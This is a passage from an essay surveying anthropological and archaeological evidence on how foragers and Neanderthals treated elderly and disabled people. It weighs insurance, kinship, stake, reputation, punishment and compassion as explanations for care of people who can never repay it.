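Inuit sometimes left old people on the ice, but rarely except during famines, although popular stories about the Arctic make it sound routine. The last known case was in 1939. Some similar stories from elsewhere seem to be pure legend. There is no good evidence that Swedish families threw their old people off cliffs, or that leaving old women to die on mountains was ever a common custom in Japan.

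Old and disabled Inuit also did a good deal of work. Simmons reports that among the Polar Inuit of Greenland, old couples, the infirm and disabled people went to the cliffs each summer to help store bird meat for the winter. Old women too feeble to travel stayed indoors and mended clothes, tanned leather and shredded dried sinew with their worn teeth. These people needed others to hunt for them, but a hunter with torn clothing can freeze to death in the Arctic, so it is hard to say whether they received more than they gave.

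Famine doesn't explain every Arctic case. An ethnographer who wrote about the Labrador Inuit in 1916 said that they treated old people with great respect but killed those who found life a burden, usually at the old person's wish. They regarded the killing as proof of devotion, and believed that people who died voluntarily and violently went to a better place near the northern lights. Simmons thought such customs began in dire need and continued after the need had passed, because people had built rituals and beliefs around them. This is plausible, but he had no records from the time the customs began.

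### Blind elders and ostrich eggs

The anthropologist Richard Lee lived in the 1960s with the !Kung of the Kalahari, who now usually go by the name Ju/'hoansi. He reported that they very rarely killed old people, and that children and grandchildren kept feeding elderly relatives long after they had stopped producing food. At one waterhole, all four elders were partly or completely blind. They still helped the people who fed them by taking part in decisions and healing.

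The !Kung also believed that some foods, such as ostrich eggs, were too dangerous for anyone but the old. In *Cultural Transmission, Technology, and Treatment of the Elderly*, Baker and Jacobsen (2024) note that such taboos are common among hunter-gatherers in many environments, and that ordinary food sharing usually also includes the old. Simmons observed that many of the forbidden foods were tasty, and that old people often manipulated the taboos to their own advantage.

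A food taboo can protect an old person's share without anyone expecting to be repaid. If a young man thinks ostrich eggs will harm him, he won't want to eat them. Young people who obey the taboo can also look forward to eating the eggs when they are old. But an old woman who can't walk still depends on someone to bring her the egg.

The textbook chapter *Aging and the Elderly* reports that elders among the San, who include the !Kung, lost status as their people were pressured into farming and herding, perhaps because fewer people needed their knowledge. Living in a settled camp makes it easier to care for elders, but people may still be unwilling to do so.

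### Children born disabled

We know much less about children disabled from birth. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson surveyed 60 societies of all kinds and found reports from 21 of them that parents killed newborns who were deformed or very ill. These reports show that people in many places considered deformity or serious illness an acceptable reason to kill a newborn, but we can't tell from them how many disabled babies parents killed and how many they raised.

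Hill and colleagues counted deaths among the Hiwi by asking people about the lives and deaths of their relatives, including those who died before peaceful contact with other Venezuelans began in 1960. Of the 74 girls recorded from birth in that earlier period, 19 (26 percent) died before their first birthday, compared with 11 of the 78 boys (14 percent). After contact, girls still died at a higher rate than boys, 33 percent compared with 25 percent, and the researchers attribute the difference mainly to the killing of baby girls.

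Most of the girls the Hiwi killed as infants could presumably have grown up to gather food and have children, so a lifelong need for help was not the only reason for the killings. Hawks notes in *High adult mortality in some contemporary hunter-gatherers* that violence was as important a cause of death as disease among Hiwi infants.

The Hiwi records don't show how disability affected an infant's chances. Hill and his colleagues counted infanticide as violence and put birth injuries, prematurity and failure to thrive under a separate heading. If parents stopped feeding a disabled baby, an informant might remember the death as either kind.

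Where parents killed babies with visible disabilities, most of the disabled adults whom anthropologists met would have disabilities that appeared later or were hard to see at birth. The two Ache hunters with mental disabilities may be examples. We can infer little from their survival about what would have happened to a baby born without legs.

Mutual insurance would give neighbours little reason to object to the killing of a disabled newborn, because they no longer risk being born with the child's condition themselves. But the parents usually make the decision, and they have a more direct reason to care about the child. Their choice may depend on whether they can feed both the baby and an older child, whether the mother has help, and what they believe about the baby. A camp that supports disabled adults could therefore still include parents who kill disabled newborns.

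### The Ik in a famine

In the 1960s, the anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived with the Ik, who farm, hunt and gather in the mountains of Uganda. In *The Mountain People* he described adults who left small children to starve and people who snatched food from the old. He called the Ik "the loveless people", and readers came to think of them as a society without kindness.

The Sapiens article *Is a More Generous Society Possible?* describes anthropologist Cathryn Townsend's stay with the Ik in 2016. They shared food with her without being asked, and the community provided meals for an elderly man who lived alone. She also ran a game in which each player decided how much of a sum of money to give someone else. The Ik gave about as much as people in other societies usually do.

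Turnbull had arrived during a famine in 1965 and 1966. A neighbouring people still call it the "year of one cup", after the government's yearly ration of one cup of maize per person. Pooling food can't help much when everyone is starving at once.

Townsend's findings make it very hard to believe that cruelty was a lasting custom among the Ik, but they don't prove that Turnbull invented what he saw. She visited fifty years later, and a game with a researcher's money is a poor test of whether people would feed a frail neighbour during a famine. Whether a survey lists the Ik as neglecting or feeding their old would depend on whether it used Turnbull's book or Townsend's fieldwork.

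The surveys may include other peoples whom someone happened to visit in a terrible year. An anthropologist who visits only in good years could easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that a society always looks after its frail members.

### Rules, rumours and deaths

Maxwell and Silverman, in *Information and Esteem*, complain that most ethnographies mention old people only in passing, if at all, and in very general terms. A sentence such as "they abandon their aged" could describe something that happened every winter, or a single death that people still talked about forty years later. Much of the evidence is also hearsay. In 2001 Anja Schulte reviewed the sources on Native North America and found that writers had relied on rumours and copied each other without credit, although she thought there was some good evidence that killing took place.

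Copied reports can make one event look like several. Counting related peoples separately can also inflate the total, because they may have inherited a single custom from common ancestors. Simmons counted three Inuit groups among his 71 peoples, and Rudmin dropped two of them for this reason. Some killings probably went uncounted too, since people who had killed an old relative might not admit it to a missionary or a government official.

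Asking how each person died is a better method than asking about customs. Hill and colleagues did this for the Hiwi and recorded 427 deaths, but informants didn't know the cause of 17 percent of them, and the list of causes has no category for neglect or being left behind. If a band left a frail woman at an old camp, the researchers might have recorded her death as old age.

### Who decides?

Many old people reportedly asked to be left behind and told their relatives they had left their own parents behind too. According to Simmons, relatives in many societies wanted to end the custom before the old were willing to give up their right to it. Some old people chose the day, the method and which child would carry it out.

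An old person's request to die or be left behind is hard to interpret. An old woman may be in pain and want to die, or she may know that her family can't carry her and ask to stay behind so that they don't have to say so. We usually know about her request only from the relatives who left her, and they have reason to remember that she wanted it. Simmons concluded that for most people in most cultures, death in old age was a degrading experience, particularly if it came late. He found reports that it brought distinct honour in only about half of the groups that killed their old.

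Family also made a difference. Married people seemed better off than the unmarried at every stage of ageing, and old men could more easily marry a younger person who would help look after them. This might leave old women with less help when they became frail. The Ache evidently treated old men and women differently, though both died. The case of the old Ik man who lived alone shows that people sometimes feed a neighbour with no family at home, at least when they have enough to eat themselves.

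### Where insurance fits, and where it doesn't

Self-interested insurers would do much of this. They would support people who could still contribute, become less willing to support those who no longer could, and give up sooner when food ran out or carrying someone slowed the band down. The accounts of old people who said they had left their own parents could also fit this explanation. Healthy people agreeing on how to treat one another might decide to share food through injuries and illnesses but not to carry anyone who could no longer walk. Each would gain from the agreement when young and lose from it when old.

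But some of what people did when they abandoned or killed someone makes little sense as self-interest. It was a widespread custom for relatives to leave the old person with water, food, fuel and a lighted fire, though they could not expect anything back. Killing is also more trouble than walking away, and people who did it often said it was kinder than leaving someone to die slowly and alone. They may have been excusing themselves. Still, families who abandoned an old person may have cared about them and been unable to take them along.

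Long-term care is harder to explain as insurance. The Ache man who was sick for four years might have recovered, and the blind !Kung elders could still heal people and give advice. But Lee wrote that the !Kung also looked after people who had become senile. Their families could not have expected them to get better, and feeding them would only have become more work.

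## What do ancient skeletons show about care for disabled people?

Anthropologists can describe only fairly recent foragers, so archaeologists have to use skeletons to learn whether people looked after disabled companions tens of thousands of years ago. A healed fracture shows that someone lived for weeks or longer after breaking a bone, and someone born with a malformation lived with it until they died. If a person in that condition could not have found food or kept up with the group alone, others must have helped.

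The weak point in this reasoning is usually the claim about what the person couldn't do. A skeleton can show that a man lost an arm, but it is harder to tell what he could do with the other one.

### From a diagnosis to a case for care

The archaeologist Lorna Tilley developed a four-stage method for making such inferences, which she calls the bioarchaeology of care. In *Introducing the Index of Care*, Tilley and Cameron present a web application that guides researchers through it. Researchers first describe the remains and diagnose the condition. Next they work out how it would have affected someone living in that place and in that way, and decide whether the person needed help. If so, they reconstruct the likely care, such as bringing food and water or nursing the person through a fever. Finally, they ask what this care suggests about the group that gave it.

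Whether a skeleton shows care depends partly on what counts as care. Tilley and Cameron (2022), in *Bioarqueología del cuidado*, describe a person with a weak grip who could manage every essential daily activity but couldn't hunt, work stone, bone or wood, or move easily over rough ground. They conclude that this person needed care. Tilley's idea of care includes "accommodation", such as making sure that someone isn't left behind when the group moves. A person who gets such help might still produce as much food as they eat, so evidence of care doesn't necessarily show that others subsidized their food.

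### The child from Cova Negra

Researchers found a piece of a child's skull, from around the right ear, while sorting animal bones from a 1989 excavation at Cova Negra, a cave in eastern Spain. The piece came from a disturbed layer of unknown age, which held material from the Neanderthals' time and from later. In *The child who lived*, Conde-Valverde, Quirós-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) compared the shape of the child's inner ear with those of Neanderthals and modern humans, and put the chance that the child was a Neanderthal at 94 percent.

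Scans showed that one of the canals that help with balance was abnormally wide and that the cochlea, the part of the ear that detects sound, was small. A bony channel leading out of the inner ear was 3.4 millimetres wide at its midpoint, compared with an average of less than half a millimetre in six other Neanderthals. An abnormal opening also connected this channel to another of the balance canals. The child would have had severe hearing loss and frequent attacks of disabling vertigo.

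Conde-Valverde and colleagues considered six syndromes that can cause malformations of this kind and ruled out five. For example, people with Pendred syndrome lack a normal bony core in the cochlea, but this child had one. Only Down syndrome fitted all the features of the ear, and doctors have reported the combination of a malformed balance canal and a small vestibule (the chamber between the canals and the cochlea) only in people with the syndrome. The diagnosis is reasonable, but it rests on the shape of one ear. The hearing loss and vertigo are more certain, because the malformations would cause both with or without Down syndrome.

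By modern standards, the width of another small canal in the bone suggests that the child was over six. Conde-Valverde and colleagues compare this with five prehistoric children whose DNA showed Down syndrome, none of whom lived past 16 months. In 1929, life expectancy with the condition was still only nine years. Babies with Down syndrome often suck weakly and learn to walk late, and Neanderthals moved around a great deal. The researchers therefore doubt that a mother could have cared for this child for years without help from others in the group.

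They also cite a wild chimpanzee with Down syndrome who lived for 23 months. Her mother cared for her with help from an older daughter, and the infant died after the daughter stopped helping.

This case matters because researchers disagree about whether Neanderthals helped companions because they could return the favour or out of compassion. Caring for an injured hunter fits both views, since he may have fed his helpers before and might do so again. The Cova Negra child had never fed anyone and was unlikely ever to do so. The adults could not have been insuring themselves against the child's condition either, because people are born with it.

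However, a healthy six-year-old hasn't repaid anyone either. The two children differ in what adults could expect from them later, and we don't know what these adults expected. They may have thought the disabled child was just slow to develop. They might even have been right to expect some return, since two Ache men with mental disabilities brought home game, mostly animals that are easy to catch. It is also hard to separate health care from ordinary childcare. Tilley treats health care as fundamentally different from raising infants, but *Care of Infants in the Past* criticises her for underestimating how demanding infant care is.

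Even if the mother had help, it may have come from the child's father, grandmother or older siblings, as it did for the chimpanzee. Parents and other relatives have their own reasons to keep a child alive, so evidence against reciprocity does not yet show that unrelated adults felt compassion.

### A one-armed man and a very short girl

Shanidar 1 was a Neanderthal man who lived in what is now Iraqi Kurdistan about 50,000 years ago and died between the ages of 40 and 50. Trinkaus and Villotte (2017) list his impairments in *External auditory exostoses and hearing loss in the Shanidar 1 Neandertal*. A blow had crushed his left eye socket and probably damaged his sight. His right arm ended above the elbow, he walked abnormally, and bony growths had left him effectively deaf in his right ear. Trinkaus and Villotte accept that he might have coped if the bad eye had been his only impairment, and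 that losing the use of an arm would have only partly reduced his ability to find food. They argue that he needed support because he had all these problems at once, and because his poor hearing would have made him easy prey for large carnivores when he was alone.

Companions could have protected him from predators simply by living with him, which would have been little trouble to them. He may also have done useful work. According to Science News' *Care-Worn Fossils* (2002), the anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler argued that he could have collected plants, prepared and cooked food, and done many other daily tasks. If so, he might not have needed others to provide most of his food.

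Romito 2, who lived in southern Italy more than 12,500 years ago, was about 110 centimetres tall and died in her late teens. Her condition shortened her limbs and limited the movement of her elbows and hands, and she would have had trouble travelling far over the mountains. In 1987 the anthropologist David Frayer and his colleagues argued that others must have fed her and helped her when the group moved. Dettwyler replied that in some African forager groups children as young as five walk with their mothers on long food-gathering trips, so Romito 2 could have followed at her own pace. Frayer later withdrew his claim, but Tilley (2015), in *Accommodating difference in the prehistoric past*, concluded that it was correct.

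Fernandes, Llanos-Lizcano and colleagues (2025), in *A 12,000-Year-Old Case of NPR2-Related Acromesomelic Dysplasia*, used DNA to show that Romito 2, whom everyone in this argument had taken for a boy, was female, and to confirm that she had a rare inherited growth disorder. Romito 1, the woman buried with an arm around her, was her mother or sister. According to the University of Vienna's *Ancient DNA reveals 12000 year old case of rare genetic disease*, they were most likely mother and daughter, and one of the study's leaders believes the girl needed her group's help with food and mobility.

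The DNA doesn't show whether she did. Fernandes and colleagues cite Tilley's earlier paper for the conclusion that her family group cared for her. They add that her diet and signs of nutritional stress were similar to those of other people at the site, which suggests that nobody gave her less to eat because of her disability. But even a healthy forager of 17 might have eaten more than she produced, so Romito 2 may have needed only a little more food from others than her healthy peers did. If anyone gave her special help, the new evidence makes her mother or sister an obvious candidate.

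### Would they have died without help?

Much of the dispute is about tooth loss. A Neanderthal jaw from Bau de l'Aubesier in France, at least 169,000 years old, had lost most of its teeth and was badly diseased. Serge Lebel and Erik Trinkaus argued that its owner had been unable to chew for at least six months, so companions must have supplied soft food or pounded and cooked tougher food. David DeGusta objected that wild monkeys and apes have survived with as much tooth loss, though nobody thinks their companions fed them.

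Science News gives other examples of apes surviving serious injuries. When the anthropologist Bruce Latimer X-rayed ape skeletons in a Cleveland museum, he found that about 12 percent of the injuries previously classified as natural fractures were healed gunshot wounds. Apes that lose a hand or foot in a snare can still climb and find food, though less well than uninjured apes.

Lebel and Trinkaus replied that most of the monkeys and apes in these studies had lost fewer than 60 percent of their teeth, and that those with the worst losses lived in the tropics, where they could eat soft plants. Neanderthals, by contrast, ate a lot of meat. Trinkaus and Villotte add that the Aubesier jaw was severely infected as well as nearly toothless. They also reject a comparison with macaques that survived with malformed limbs, because people had been feeding those animals.

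I think the comparison with apes greatly weakens any argument based on a single lost hand, eye or set of teeth. The comparison matters less for someone who couldn't move around. A boy from Windover in Florida, who died at about 15, some 7,500 years ago, had spina bifida, limbs wasted from disuse and a long-standing infection in one leg. I doubt he could have fed himself or moved between camps without help.

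Ape mothers sometimes keep infants with congenital disorders alive for a long time. Trinkaus and Villotte attribute the survival of an abnormally developed Neanderthal child from Pech-de-l'Azé in France to its mother. But they think two much older fossils show care beyond anything ape mothers provide: a child from Sima de los Huesos in Spain whose skull bones had fused too early, and a person from Salé in Morocco with a twisted neck. However, human mothers feed their children for much longer than ape mothers do, so surviving past the age when an ape mother would stop helping doesn't show that the rest of the group helped.

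### Who is missing from the record?

One survivor's skeleton can't show how disabled people were usually treated. Suppose 95 of every 100 families let babies with a certain disability die and five raise them. If archaeologists can recognise the condition only in the bones of older children, every case they find will come from a family that provided care.

Larger samples can help. *Bioarchaeology of Care through Population-Level Analyses* studies care in samples of several dozen to several thousand skeletons, according to its publisher, University Press of Florida. Researchers can't do the same for a single Neanderthal community because the known skeletons are spread over most of Europe and western Asia and more than 200,000 years. A group that carried its injured and a group that abandoned them may have lived thousands of years apart.

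Trinkaus and Thomas Berger noticed that few Neanderthals in the skeletal sample had a disabling leg injury when they died. They took this as evidence that groups left behind people who could no longer walk, whose skeletons are therefore missing from the sample. In *Calculated or caring?*, Spikins, Needham and colleagues (2018) reply that the sample is small and that several Neanderthals recovered from serious leg injuries. They add that the best-preserved skeletons come from caves that are hard to reach, so people who couldn't walk may have stayed somewhere more accessible.

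That is possible, but it doesn't tell us whether anyone stayed with them. The people who recovered may also have been a minority of those who broke a leg. The missing skeletons fit either explanation, and accounts of recent foragers describe both bands that carried people and bands that left them.

Two recent studies describe more survivors but don't resolve this problem. Gayoung Lee's *A Spear Wound Likely Killed This Neanderthal* (2026) describes Shanidar A, a Neanderthal who lived about 75,000 years ago. He or she survived a facial injury that split a tooth and later died, probably from a spear through the shoulder blade. CENIEH's *New clues to health, violence and funerary behaviour in early 'Homo sapiens'* describes a healed jaw injury, apparently from a sharp object, in the early modern human Qafzeh 25. Both people may have needed help eating for a while, but neither injury shows that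 they were permanently unable to feed themselves.

### Who helped, and why?

Even when someone clearly needed help, their skeleton rarely shows whether it came from one relative or many neighbours, and it shows even less about how the helpers felt. Dettwyler (1991), in *Can paleopathology provide evidence for "compassion"?*, argued that we can't infer other people's motives or a disabled person's quality of life from physical impairments in a skeleton. In Mali, where she did fieldwork, some disabled people had respected jobs, while others were routinely beaten and jeered at.

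Some animals also give effective care without any apparent need for compassion. *Why Care* (Kessler 2020) describes termite-hunting ants that carry injured nest-mates home and lick their wounds. Eighty percent of treated ants recover, compared with 10 percent of untreated ones. Ants that have lost one or two legs can hunt again, but those that have lost five are left behind, apparently because they can't get into position to be carried.

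Spikins and colleagues, who include Tilley, think the treatment of dying Neanderthals does reveal something about why others helped them. La Ferrassie 1, a man from France who died at between 40 and 55, had new bone growth on his limbs that usually accompanies serious lung or heart disease. He had probably been ill for two to 14 months. They argue that he became unable to hunt or gather and that his companions must have realised he would not recover, so their help could only have been meant to comfort him as he died.

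If this reconstruction is right, nobody fed him in the hope of getting meat from him later. But the people who fed him could still have been following a rule that protected them too, since any of them might develop a fatal illness. Spikins and colleagues suggest that people who help others earn trust and are more likely to get help when they need it. As evidence that illness is common among living foragers, they cite the Ache study as showing that young men can't hunt on about one day in three. However, the study reports that adults were sick on only about 6.5 percent of days.

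People disabled from birth are a better test of whether insurance explains care. If the Cova Negra child and Romito 2 needed as much help as researchers think, they are evidence that not all care was insurance. But close relatives could have provided that help, so neither skeleton shows that a wider group would support someone who could never repay it.

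## What besides insurance could sustain people who can never repay?

If a mother or sister looked after Romito 2, she might not have expected any food in return. People have other reasons to feed someone who can never repay them, and several could be present in the same camp. But these reasons don't all apply to the same people, so a woman's reason for feeding her disabled brother may not extend to a disabled stranger.

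### Feeding relatives

Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection can favour feeding a relative who never returns the food if rb > c. Here r is the relatedness between giver and recipient, b is the number of extra children the recipient has because of the food, and c is the number of children the giver loses by giving it away.

Suppose that feeding a sick woman for a season reduces the number of children her helper has by 0.1 on average, and that the woman recovers and has one more child as a result. If she is the helper's sister, rb is 0.5, well above 0.1. If she is a first cousin, rb is 0.125, barely enough. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* reports that adults in Agta camps have an average relatedness of only 0.074 to the other adults, so rb for an average campmate would be below 0.1 and fail the test.

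If the woman survives but will never have another child or help raise anyone else's, b is zero, and so is rb, even for a sister. Hamilton's rule therefore has much the same gap as insurance, except that the missing return is descendants instead of food.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because natural selection acts on general tendencies and not on single decisions. In *The Evolution of Generosity*, McCullough and Pedersen (2013) define b and c as a trait's effects over a lifetime, counting everyone it leads its bearer to help. Suppose a woman feeds any sister who can't feed herself. Half of these sisters recover, and feeding each of them leaves the woman with 0.1 fewer children. The other half never recover, and feeding each of them leaves her with 0.3 fewer. The average c is 0.2 and the average rb is 0.25, so the tendency to feed sisters can spread even though half of the feeding produces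 no descendants. A woman who fed only the sisters who were going to recover would leave even more descendants, but she would have to know in advance which ones they were.

If people care for dependants mainly because of kinship, those with close family in camp should do well and those without should go hungry. Family networks do provide most caregiving today (70 to 90 percent, by an estimate Kessler cites), and Tsimane families in need get food mainly from close relatives.

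Kinship is a much weaker reason for a whole camp to support someone. Across 34 forager populations, the average relatedness within groups is 0.080, compared with 0.27 among African wild dogs, 0.34 among meerkats and 0.46 among Damaraland mole-rats. In an Agta camp of 18 adults, the average is equivalent to living with two or three siblings and about fourteen non-relatives. Still, almost every Agta adult has a kinship tie to at least one other adult in camp, so nearly all disabled adults would have someone to turn to.

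In-laws also have shared interests. A man isn't related to his brother's wife, but he will be related to her children. Counting such ties in the Agta study raised the average shared interest between campmates from 0.074 to 0.154. But this measure is about future children, so it is least relevant to dependants who won't have any.

### A stake in someone's survival

People can benefit from keeping someone alive without being related to them. The biologist Gilbert Roberts replaced relatedness (r) in Hamilton's rule with "stake" (s), so that helping is worthwhile when sb > c. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird, Roberts and a colleague, 2021) lists marriage, long partnerships and the safety of a larger group among the things that create a stake. The recipient doesn't have to repay the help or even know about it. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation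 but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) gives the example of a shade tree, which anyone who sits under it has a reason to keep alive even though the tree can't know they helped.

In *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence*, Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues (2018) compare interdependent relationships to riding a Ferris wheel. Two people in the same car rise and fall together, while people in opposite cars have opposing interests. Their examples of shared interests include couples with children, soldiers in the same unit and Maasai partners who give each other cattle in times of need.

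People who bring in no food can still matter to others in this way. Childcare is the best-documented example. Chaudhary and colleagues found that unrelated campmates and siblings were the groups most involved in looking after Agta and BaYaka children. Adults of reproductive age provided about half of the unrelated campmates' care, and others, perhaps including some people past childbearing, provided the rest. A man who can't walk far can still keep toddlers away from the fire. Reciprocity was the best predictor of who looked after unrelated Agta children, so he might be earning his food through childcare, which an anthropologist who measures only the food people bring in would miss.

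Craft can have the same effect, as with the old Inuit women who mended hunters' clothes. A person's presence can be useful too, since even a blind man can hear a leopard and shout. McCullough and Pedersen note that animals in larger groups are often better at spotting predators and holding on to food, and think researchers have paid too little attention to this possibility in humans. Sznycer, Delton and colleagues, in *The ecological rationality of helping others*, add that friends may come to understand each other so well that each would be hard to replace, which could make one generous even when the other is gravely ill.

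A stake of this kind protects someone only if others would be worse off after that person's death, and Barclay and colleagues note that people may become less able to benefit others as they age. Stakes can also be unequal, as when a bedridden man depends on his daughter for everything but she depends on him for very little.

Aktipis (2015) points out in *Principles of cooperation across systems* that people past childbearing may have a greater stake in someone else than in themselves. Natural selection could then favour giving that person food even when they are hungrier themselves. This might partly explain why some old people asked to be left behind, if the reports that they did are true.

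Experiments suggest that people act on such stakes. In a series Barclay describes, volunteers played a repeated game with a partner and could secretly pay to help that partner between rounds. They helped more when their help would keep the partner in the game than when it would just earn the partner more money, but only if the partner had cooperated with them. They were also less willing to keep a partner in the game when a good replacement was available. Both findings suggest that someone who can no longer contribute may be less likely to get this kind of help.

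The idea is also hard to test in the field. Aktipis and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to measure how much one person's actions affect another's survival and reproduction, and suggest asking people how far they think their fates are linked. But people may misjudge this, and others can manipulate their judgment, for example by calling them "brother". If researchers treat every act of care as evidence of a hidden stake, no observation could count against the theory.

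### Care as proof that someone can be trusted

A man who feeds someone who will never hunt again may gain hunting partners, allies or a wife. His neighbours can rule out that he is doing it to get meat in return, as he might be if he fed the camp's best hunter through an illness, so they may conclude that he is safe to rely on.

Barclay and colleagues built a mathematical model of how helping can create trust. One person has a chance to help another, who then decides whether to trust the helper, and the helper can repay that trust or betray it. Helping is an honest signal if only people who would repay the trust gain overall by helping. Suppose a helper gives up 5 units and gains 1 unit for each month of being trusted. A man who means to stay for a year gains 7 units overall, so he has a reason to help, while a man who plans to leave after three months loses 2 and has no reason to.

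In this model, the person who receives help also decides whether to trust the helper. A disabled person may have little to entrust to anyone, so onlookers would have to reward the carer instead. They might do so because they could become helpless themselves and would want neighbours who would feed them. They might also need someone to mind their children. A toddler can't repay a kindness or report an unkindness, so how a woman treats a helpless adult may be a better guide to how she'll treat the toddler than how she treats a good hunter.

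Among the Martu of Australia's Western Desert, generosity can bring this kind of trust. Women hunt small animals and cook them at a shared hearth. A hunter divides her catch with her hunting partner before both share their portions so that everyone present gets about the same amount of meat. The best hunters give away the largest fraction and don't get more meat in return. But women who share a high proportion of their catch become known as generous and find better hunting partners. Sharing most of a small catch helps a woman's reputation more than keeping a lot of a large one. Similarly, Ache people who fell sick got more help if they had given away a large share of their food.

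The women say the benefits go well beyond hunting partnerships. They speak of *pukurrpa*, the happiness and trust that come from living in a close, supportive group, where a woman can leave her children knowing that a friend will look after them.

Barclay's later model shows how much more a person can be willing to give up to help a partner when others are watching. The partner may soon become unable to cooperate, and help makes this less likely. In the table, each period of cooperation is worth 2 units, and help raises the partner's chance of remaining available from 80 to 90 percent. In the last column, everyone sees a refusal and stops cooperating with the person who refused.

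| Chance of finding a replacement partner | Most worth paying in secret | Most worth paying in public |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 unit | 9 units |
| 50% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 9.9 |

Because foragers change camps often and can usually find new partners, they may have little reason to help a partner in secret but a strong reason to be seen helping. If the person in trouble can never contribute, the helper's whole return must come from onlookers. If we adapt the same numbers, with a 50 percent chance of finding another partner, it is worth sacrificing up to 5 units to help when every onlooker shuns people who refuse, but only 0.5 units when one in ten does.

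Much depends on whether onlookers admire a man for feeding a helpless neighbour or think him a fool for doing so while his own children are hungry. Barclay and colleagues also found that an act that burdens the person doing it can work as a signal even if it benefits no one, and they give religious rituals as an example of a burdensome way to show commitment. Reputation can therefore explain why people take on burdens to look trustworthy, but not why they feed disabled people rather than, say, endure a painful ceremony.

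Reputation may also matter less among people who know each other well. McCullough and Pedersen cite an experiment in which people stopped relying on reports of how someone had treated others once they had dealt with that person themselves. If the same holds in a small camp, caring for a disabled person would impress newcomers more than old neighbours. Neither the Martu nor the Ache research measured what people gain by caring for someone with a lifelong disability.

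### Rules backed by punishment

A group can make people give support they otherwise wouldn't. Suppose that feeding a disabled man leaves each of his neighbours 1 unit worse off a month, and that anyone who refuses faces scolding and ridicule as bad as losing 3 units. Even a neighbour who dislikes him will help. Punishing people is unpleasant, so the group may also have to punish those who let offenders off. But once everyone expects punishment, few people break the rule, so little punishment is needed.

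The same threat could uphold the opposite rule. If the custom is to leave behind anyone who can't walk, and a woman would lose 3 units as punishment for staying with her brother, she may abandon him even though she would gladly have given up 1 unit to feed him. This is why Boyd and Richerson titled their 1992 paper *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. Punishment can explain why a group keeps feeding its disabled members once it has a rule that they must be fed, but not why it has that rule instead of the Ache's old custom of killing women who could no longer keep up.

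The BaYaka enforce sharing gently. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, they, like the Hadza, must share with anyone who asks. They divide cooked meals according to kinship, how near people live and how much they need. They seldom punish a particular person for being selfish. Instead, adults blame unsuccessful hunts on bad sharing, condemn selfishness in general terms in public speeches, and act out satirical scenes about it. They also believe that failing to share angers the forest and puts future food at risk, which could deter someone even when nobody is watching.

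The BaYaka have different rules for outsiders. Their neighbours, the Bandongo, hire BaYaka men to hunt and give them part of the meat and an agreed gift, such as a headlamp. BaYaka women help build Bandongo houses in exchange for palm wine and a manioc dish. The two peoples often describe each other as kin, but much of what passes between them is payment for work. An outsider too disabled to work would have little to offer in return.

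Cultural group selection is one explanation of why some rules spread and others don't. In this theory, as Smith (2020) describes it in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, social learning, rewards and punishment keep each group to its own rules, whatever they are, and groups whose rules make them cooperate better then outcompete the rest. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* adds that norms and conformity can make the members of a group much more alike in behaviour than in genes, which strengthens the effect of competition between groups.

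The best field evidence for the theory that competition between cultural groups produced large-scale cooperation comes from herders. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, recorded the beliefs and willingness to cooperate of 759 people from nine clans in four Kenyan herding peoples. People were more willing to cooperate with members of groups whose culture was more like their own, as the theory predicts. But they might also prefer partners whose rules they understand, even if their groups had never competed.

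It is also unclear whether competition between groups would favour those that support people who can't contribute, since this leaves less food for everyone else. Such a group could still outcompete others if its hunters and fighters took more risks because they knew they would be looked after if maimed. That would favour a rule of supporting injured adults, but it gives a group no obvious advantage in raising a child who was born disabled.

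Critics doubt the theory's assumptions about how people learn. *Why humans might help strangers* cites models in which people who don't simply copy the majority do better than those who do, and other models in which copying the majority makes it harder for helping to evolve. Groups with cooperative rules may also end up competing with each other, which would cancel part of their advantage.

Smith concludes that people seem to judge their group's rules and reshape them to suit themselves, rather than adopt them unquestioningly. In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) describe a rival view in which people everywhere share an evolved psychology for cooperating in groups. If able people do reshape the rules to suit themselves, a disabled person's safety depends on able people's interests or sympathies.

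### Compassion that began with infants

Human babies are unusually helpless. At birth their brains have about 30 percent of their adult mass, compared with about 40 percent in chimpanzees, and they can't cling to their mothers or move around. In *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025), Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues argue that mothers came to rely on other people's help early in human evolution, before brains reached their present size. People who readily responded to a helpless infant would have helped more of the group's children survive, and the same response could then extend to a helpless adult.

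Two kinds of evidence support this. Primate species that rely more on helpers to raise their young are also readier to help others without being asked, and humans fit the pattern. People also care for the sick in many of the ways parents care for infants, such as by feeding, carrying and guarding them. Kessler cites research suggesting that both kinds of care involve the same brain systems, in which oxytocin reduces the urge to keep away and dopamine increases the urge to approach.

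Researchers disagree about whether to call humans cooperative breeders. McCullough and Pedersen say humans are not, because human societies have no caste of helpers who don't reproduce. Chaudhary and colleagues think "communal breeding" better describes the childcare that unrelated parents exchange, since cooperative breeding evolved in groups of close relatives. But the argument about compassion depends only on the less disputed claim that people other than the mother regularly looked after children.

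Even if compassion evolved because it helped children and useful companions to survive, people can feel it for those who can never repay them, because the reason a motive evolved can differ from what the person who has it wants. McCullough and Pedersen give the example of people who evolved to help likely partners because those partners would repay them. Natural selection could have achieved this by making people help anyone who spoke with a familiar accent. Someone with that habit wouldn't be thinking about repayment, and would still help a person with the right accent who could never repay anything.

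Kessler describes an extreme example of a motive that continues after its usual benefit has gone. A chimpanzee mother carried her dead infant for over two months, while the body swelled and then mummified. One leading explanation is that this behaviour is a by-product of the bond between mother and infant. A man who feeds his senile father may likewise be acting on an attachment that usually helped his ancestors' families, and he may want only for his father to be comfortable. Tooby and Cosmides observe that many people become angry when they first hear that friendship is only an exchange of favours, and that many enjoy helping with no thought of reward.

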